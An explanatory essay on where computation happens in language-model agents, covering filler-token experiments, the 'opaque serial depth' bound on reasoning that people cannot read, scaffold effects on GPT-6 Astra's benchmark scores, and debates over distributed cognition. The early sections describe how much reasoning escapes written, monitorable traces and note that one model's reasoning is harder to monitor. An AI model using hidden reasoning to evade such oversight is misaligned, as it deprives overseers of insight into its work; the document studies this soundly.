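Models can fit several steps into one pass. Researchers saw this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where components representing Texas linked Dallas to Austin. To measure how much a model can do this way, researchers make it answer immediately. Some also insert filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer, because each filler token gives the network another set of activations to use. The filler is the same whatever the problem, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. It therefore lets the model do more work in parallel, but not a longer sequence of steps.

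*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that transformers trained for the purpose could use dots in this way on some tasks, but that dots did not help Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common tests. Newer models do benefit from filler. In December 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on relatively easy competition mathematics problems without letting it reason in writing. The model solved 45 percent of them without filler and 51 percent when filler such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and repeating the problem had a similar effect.

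Redwood Research also tested questions that require a model to combine two or three facts, and found that counting from 1 to 300 before the answer greatly helped the most capable models. It warns that its questions weren't very diverse. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler improved accuracy on several tasks, including systems of equations. The gains grew with the length of the filler, then levelled off, and shrank when the filler was very long. The log of such a run contains the filler and the answer, so an analyst would need the model's activations to see any extra computation.

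Models still seem able to do only a small amount of work without written steps. Redwood Research estimates that, under this condition, Opus 4.5 solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.5 minutes, and that this time has been doubling every nine months. The human times are estimates, generated by Opus 4.5, of how long a typical entrant in AIME, an American school competition, would take. Opus 4.5 is no longer among the newest models.

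### Bounding the unreadable steps

Tests show what models have managed so far without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure, opaque serial depth, that sets an upper limit in advance on how many operations a model can do in sequence without writing. They break a network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and mark the states that people can read, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path between readable states.

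Work done in parallel doesn't add to a computation's depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two. A network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits. For the Gemma 3 family of open models, these run from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 to the largest model's limit.

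Other designs allow far longer hidden sequences:

| Design | What opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | The number of layers and, slowly, the length of the context |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from each token to the next | The number of tokens |
| Model that feeds its last activations back in instead of a written token | The number of layers times the number of such steps |
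| Agent with a memory of stored activations | The number of times it writes to that memory, with no fixed limit |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply the idea to whole agents. If an agent compacts its context into text, keeps notes in text or exchanges text with other agents, its depth stays that of one pass at full context length. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token in each layer and a context of *S* tokens, they give the approximation

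depth ≈ *L*(4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the context adds 60, while doubling the layers doubles the depth. None of the open models they examined that reason in text exceeds 17,000. Their elementary operations differ from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

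Sheffield and colleagues exclude from the system any computer that the model reaches through tool calls. A model could start a billion-step program with one line, and the model's opaque serial depth wouldn't change. The measure therefore limits only hidden work in the model, and an analyst has to account for programs separately.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret the states between rounds, and at 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues judge reasoning text by how developers built the model, counting it as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human writing and similar material, even if later training has made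 it garbled. This criterion lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

OpenAI has released little information about the depth of its models. Its chief scientist says its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They think greater depth may be part of the reason, but say the cause is unclear.

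### One model in two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra in two scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games. OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on them by keeping the model's reasoning and compacting its context. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra on games it doesn't publish.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects what to carry forward in visible notes. Astra wrote very short notes, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` for a plan to change the lengths of some mechanisms. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

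ARC Prize's headline figures are 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table compares the two setups at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
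| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

This is strong evidence that Astra's score depends on the scaffold, because the gap is large at every setting and the model and games are the same. As in OpenAI's test, the scores don't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of compaction. The higher-scoring setup also leaves an analyst less to read, because much of the information carried between moves is in the private reasoning instead of the notes.

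ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for moving patrols, then used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize says these results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The gap between the scaffolds depends on the effort setting, so the 35.9 points at maximum effort shouldn't be read as the scaffold's share of the work. Moving from the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2 percent) to the Provider Adapter with maximum effort (98.6 percent) adds 63.4 points. If we change the scaffold first, it adds 61.5 points and the extra effort adds 1.9. If we raise the effort first, that adds 27.5 points and the scaffold adds 35.9. The scaffold's Shapley value, the average of its gains in the two orders,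 is 48.7 points, but this doesn't measure how much computing the scaffold did.

The amount of computing and the score can even move in opposite directions. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The model had less to process because the scaffold kept results the model had already produced.

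## What a trace can show about where computation happens

Astra's scores depend heavily on the scaffold, but they don't show which part of the agent did the computing. Part of the difficulty is that a question about where a calculation happens can mean any of these:

- **Place:** where does one state physically turn into the next?
- **Dependence:** which parts would change the result if they were different?
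- **Ability:** which system can do this kind of task?

### Place, dependence and ability in the refunds run

In the refunds run, the model wrote a script, which calculated that South's refunds grew by 40 percent. The additions took place in the memory of the Python process, after the model call that wrote the script had ended. That call may have run on chips in another country.

The result depends on much more than that process. If the user had asked for the largest increase in dollars, the model would presumably have written a different formula, and the answer would have been West. Python would still have calculated the same six totals.

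Python can't answer the user's question without a script, and the model can't answer it without access to the files, but the two together can. A single trace doesn't establish this ability, because it covers only one pair of files and ability depends on what would happen with other figures. A developer would have to try many pairs and specify which ones the agent should be able to handle. For example, the script handles any whole-dollar amounts but not inconsistent spellings of a region's name.

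Now suppose the company saves the script and runs it automatically next year on new files with the same names. This run makes no model calls. The table compares it with the two earlier versions of the task.

| | Model writes a script | Model adds in writing | Saved script runs next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the additions | The Python process | The model's own processing, one written sum after another | The Python process |
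| What the answer depends on | The records, the request, the model, the script and Python | The records, the request, the model and its earlier sums | The records, the script and Python; last year's request and model only through the script |
| System able to answer for new figures | The model with file tools and Python | The model with file tools and a large enough window, if it adds accurately | The script with Python, for files in the same format and growth in percent |

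In the first version, the additions happen in one part, but the answer depends on several parts, and the ability belongs to a combination of parts. It may be right to say both that Python did the calculation and that the agent did it.

### Hutchins's argument in premises

When Hutchins says that a cockpit remembers its speeds, he is making a claim about ability. He doesn't number his premises, but his argument amounts to this:

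1. The task is a mapping from inputs to results, such as from the aircraft's weight and airspeed to a flap setting.
2. The crew and instruments carry out the mapping through a series of re-encodings.
3. No single part performs the whole series.
4. The ability therefore belongs to the functional system.

Hutchins also warns against crediting one part with what the system does. He concludes that the cockpit's memory doesn't consist mainly of the pilots' memories. A complete theory of individual memory would explain why a cockpit needs so many external devices, but not how the cockpit remembers. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins accuses cognitive science of the same mistake on a larger scale, because it attributed the properties of people interacting with their surroundings to whatever is inside the people. He admits that his ship study gave a "profoundly incomplete" account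 of how the interaction produces those properties.

When an agent resumes yesterday's work, a user may credit the model with remembering it, even though the model kept nothing and the scaffold supplied a progress file. Users can also make the opposite mistake, crediting the whole system for something the model can do alone, if an agent with a search tool answers a question from the model's weights without searching.

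The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises without a rule for assigning abilities. One rule is that an ability belongs to the smallest system that performs the whole series. Everyday speech often follows a different rule. We say that a carpenter can drive nails, even though the carpenter needs a hammer, because the carpenter plans and controls the work. Someone could accept all three premises and still say that the model has the ability and uses Python as a tool.

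### Which mapping, and at what level

For the first premise, Hutchins relied on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the representations and procedures it uses, and from the physical parts that carry them out. Hutchins (1995) argues in *Cognition in the Wild* that one description of what navigators compute covers every known technical form of navigation, even though Western and Micronesian navigators use very different representations. Similarly, the script and the written sums can compute the same growth rates by different procedures.

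But the refunds request didn't specify a single mapping, because "grew most" could mean dollars or percent. The script's text shows which mapping it implements for every pair of files it can read. The written sums show only how the model treated one pair, and another run might use the other measure. Neither version shows which measure the user wanted. Blomberg reports a similar concern from Kaptelinin and Nardi, who study how people use computers. They think Hutchins's approach suits highly structured systems with an overall goal, because activity without such a goal is hard to treat as problem solving.

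The second and third premises depend on how finely the analyst divides the run. A trace of files alone would show the refunds records and then a note about South, but not the additions that happened between them. A trace of tokens would show the script and the line it printed, but not the running totals. A trace of the model's activations might show how it settled on percentages, but none of the script's additions, because those happened outside the model. The three traces are consistent about where the additions happened, but they show different steps and use different definitions of a part.

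This makes the third premise very easy to satisfy, because no single line of the script performs the whole calculation and no single layer of the network produces the whole report. A pocket calculator also counts as distributed if its circuits are treated as the parts.

Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, accepts that there is always some way to see a process as distributed, and that "centralized" and "distributed" are relative to a scale. He calls distributed cognition a perspective that makes no empirical claims, so no experiment could refute it. On this account, Zhou and colleagues did not report a finding when they called an agent's intelligence distributed. Showing that a particular step happened in a particular part of the agent, or that changing that part changed the answer, would be a finding.

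Hutchins tries to discover a system's boundaries by looking for places where less information flows. Blomberg compares this with a criterion from the philosopher John Haugeland, who defines a component as a region whose parts exchange far more with one another than with anything outside it. The ship's navigation team doesn't fit this criterion well as a single component because, as Blomberg points out, the bearing takers communicate with the bridge over a telephone line that carries only brief, well-defined messages.

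A language agent fits even less well. Take a model with 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, at 16 bits per number. For each token, the layers' outputs have room for

60 × 8,192 × 16 ≈ 7.9 million bits

The token that the model finally writes, from a vocabulary of 200,000, carries at most

log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits

The activations add no information about the task, but they have far more capacity than the channel between the model and the Python process. By this criterion, the model and the Python process are therefore separate components.

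According to Blomberg, the philosopher Andy Clark rejects this criterion. Clark instead asks whether learning has shaped an inner process to rely on information being available outside it. MiniMax trained M2 with its earlier reasoning in view, and M2 did worse without that reasoning. So Clark's criterion would give some support for counting the reasoning text as part of the same system, even though the text passes through the narrow channel. An analyst can use traces and reruns to collect evidence on whether either criterion is met, but has to choose between the criteria on other grounds.

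### Being connected and being a part

Clark also holds that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner regularly uses it, can easily consult it and trusts its contents. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that being connected to a process doesn't make something part of it, and they call assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, a nerve releases a chemical that makes a muscle contract, but releasing the chemical is not part of the contraction. An agent's progress file could easily meet Clark's conditions, but Adams and Aizawa would say this shows only that the file and the model are connected.

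*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) makes the related point that something can help explain an event or process without being part of it. A historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, a psychologist may need to study someone's tools to understand their thinking, even if the tools are not part of it.

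The best defense of Hutchins's argument is that it doesn't require the dial to be part of the pilot, or the script to be part of the model. A nerve is not part of a muscle, but both are part of the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot pan. Similarly, the script's additions aren't part of any model call, but they are steps between the records and the report. Unlike the German economy of the 1920s, they happen during the process and turn one of its states into the next.

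An account of where computation happens needs a limit, because a run depends even on the computer's power supply. It can reasonably include only what carries task information or determines how one state becomes the next. In a script that calculates growth from totals, changing a refund changes a total, so the variable that holds the total counts. Editing the growth formula can change the answer even when the totals stay the same, so the formula counts too. The power supply doesn't count, because any other working supply would give the same result. A developer can check whether a part counts by changing it and rerunning the script.

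That test identifies the parts of a computation, but Adams and Aizawa require more before they call a process cognitive. They argue that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't depend on social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but nobody assigned meanings to the states of a driver's brain. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they allowed that cognition could extend beyond the brain, but said nobody had shown that it currently does.

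By Adams and Aizawa's standard, the word "South" in a file and the variable names in the script have their meaning by convention. The model's activations are harder to classify, because training set the weights that produce them and nobody agreed on what each pattern would mean. They resemble brain activity in that respect, but this doesn't show that they have the kind of content Adams and Aizawa require. Researchers can trace what a pattern responds to and what it changes without settling whether it has such content.

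Adams and Aizawa also contrast brains with devices such as DVD players and mobile phones, which process information but, they write, can't handle language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Phones now do both. But Adams and Aizawa's main claim was that brains and devices process information differently, which could still be true of devices that do the same tasks.

Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, maintains that minds can extend into the world and blames much of the dispute over this claim on "crossed wires". Some of the disagreement concerns what the claim covers. Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, points to Adams and Aizawa's distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition. A cognitive system could include a notebook without any thinking happening in the notebook.

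Rupert holds that thinking depends heavily on its surroundings but stays inside the person. He argues that this explains the same results with less change to existing theory. On his view, the refunds run would involve a model that relies on a script, while on Clark's, the model and script might form a single system. Both descriptions fit the same log and rerun results, so tracing can't show which is right.

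Both objections are compatible with the claim that the larger system computes. Rupert allows that groups may act as computational systems "of a sort", and Blomberg reports that Adams and Aizawa see Hutchins's work as a theory of naturally occurring computation.

### Whether the system must be an agent

Blomberg accepts that a navigation team can be treated as a computational system, but asks why cognitive science should study it as a unit. He doubts that extending individual minds into their tools is enough to justify this. He argues that the case depends on the stronger claim that the team itself is an agent that can perceive, remember and reason. Critics can answer that the members' actions and conversations explain everything the team does, and that only the plotter, perhaps with one or two others, knows the ship's position.

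He tentatively suggests that a group could be an agent by computing with representations that play a role in the group but that no member has as their own. The refunds run contains something similar. The growth rates for North and West existed only as program variables that no person or model call read, but they helped determine that South came first.

If that were enough for agency, a person using a spreadsheet with hidden columns would form a group agent with it. But Blomberg expects that a real group agent could not be adequately explained in terms of its members alone. Twelve lines of code explain what happened in this part of the run, so this part provides little evidence of a further agent.

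Engineers call these systems agents, but that doesn't settle Blomberg's question. Claims about what the systems can do don't depend on the answer. For example, a thermostat and a boiler can together keep a room at 20 degrees, which neither can do alone, and we can explain how without calling the pair an agent. Blomberg sees no problem with following representations through a workplace to understand the work and improve its technology.

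### Whether the word "cognition" helps

The sociologist Graham Button admired Hutchins's account of navigation but argued that it would be just as convincing without the cognitive vocabulary. Blomberg cites Button and Latour as objecting that redefining cognition to include teams would be arbitrary and redundant, since the social sciences already study organisations. Button later published the article *Against 'distributed cognition'* (2008).

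The refunds trace supports him on this point. Its ten steps explain how the report came to name the wrong measure. The word "cognition" appears in none of them, and adding it wouldn't help anyone find the fault.

Removing the vocabulary of representation would lose more. A plain list of events could record that a script finished, the model saved a file and the scaffold compacted the context, but not show that the phrase "in percentage terms" had disappeared. Hutchins used the same vocabulary to discover the unplanned use of the orange speed marker. Neither discovery depends on the cockpit or the agent having a mind.

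Blomberg describes another possible reply, from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere, who treats "cognition" as a technical term that specialists may define as they like. Giere counts a system as cognitive if it produces knowledge, but he locates the knowledge of the ship's position in the plotter's head and doesn't say that the team believes or remembers anything. This use of "cognition" is harmless as long as nobody takes it as evidence that the system has beliefs.

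Button also objected to computational theories of the mind. Hutchins says in *Cognition in the Wild* that he makes no special commitment about the computations inside individuals, but he still describes the navigation team as a computational system, and a critic can reject that description. Language agents raise no comparable dispute, because the model and Python run on computers and literally compute. This makes the computational claim easier to establish for an agent than for a ship's crew, but it doesn't make the claim about mind any easier to establish.

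### Is the model the only interpreter?

One objection is that a language agent's ability belongs to the model, and the rest of the system is equipment. This objection applies less easily to a ship's bridge, where several people interpret signs. In the refunds run, one model did nearly all the interpreting. It read the request, chose a meaning for "grew most", interpreted the column names and wrote every text from the script to the report. The files only stored text, and Python only did arithmetic.

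Hutchins's own account gives this some support, since he says that much of the cockpit's remembering consists of a person interpreting symbols instead of recalling them. The effects of replacing parts of an agent also suggest that the model has a special role. Another programming language could replace Python in the refunds run with little effect, but Valente's agent worked poorly until he changed its model.

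However, programs can pass results to one another without going through the model, as with the meeting transcript in Anthropic's example. Within the refunds script, one function produces the totals, and the next lines use them to compute growth and pick the largest. The script treats "South" as the name of a group and 38 as an amount to add to that group's total. If interpretation means acting on a symbol by a rule that fits what the symbol stands for, the script also interprets symbols.

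If real interpretation requires understanding, tracing can't settle whether the script or the model interprets anything, because a trace can't show that either one understands.

A better version of the objection is that the model is more flexible than its tools. The script treats "south" as a fourth region, while a capable model reading the same record would probably recognise it as the third. This difference is important, and a developer could measure it by changing spellings, column names and date formats, then checking which steps still produce the right result. For most agents, this would probably show that the model handles most of the inputs nobody planned for.

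The script's formula for growth just carries out the model's interpretation, because it records the model's choice of percentages. The objection could extend this to the whole script, since the model wrote it. But the script also uses Python's program for reading tables, which other people wrote, and by the same reasoning that program's work would belong to them.

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins argues that people can spread a computation over time by preparing partial results, and even the means of computing, in advance. Somebody worked out the speeds on the MD-80's cards long before the flight, but the crew still has to choose the card. Likewise, the model's work explains why the script contains a particular formula, and running the script explains how the records became totals.

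The difference matters when the saved script runs next year without a model. If a clerk has typed "south" in some of the new records, the result will be wrong, though a model might have noticed the problem.

The model also doesn't control everything that affects its interpretation. In the refunds run, the reading tool limited which records the model saw, and the scaffold controlled when the context was compacted. In Zhang and colleagues' recursive design, a program can control when to call a model and which piece of text to give it. The model still interprets the text, but the program controls the order of the work.

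The wrong measure in the final report shows why it helps to distinguish the meanings of "where". The error arose in a model call, but it probably also depended on the scaffold's compaction. Finding out whether the agent is able to report such comparisons reliably would take many more runs.
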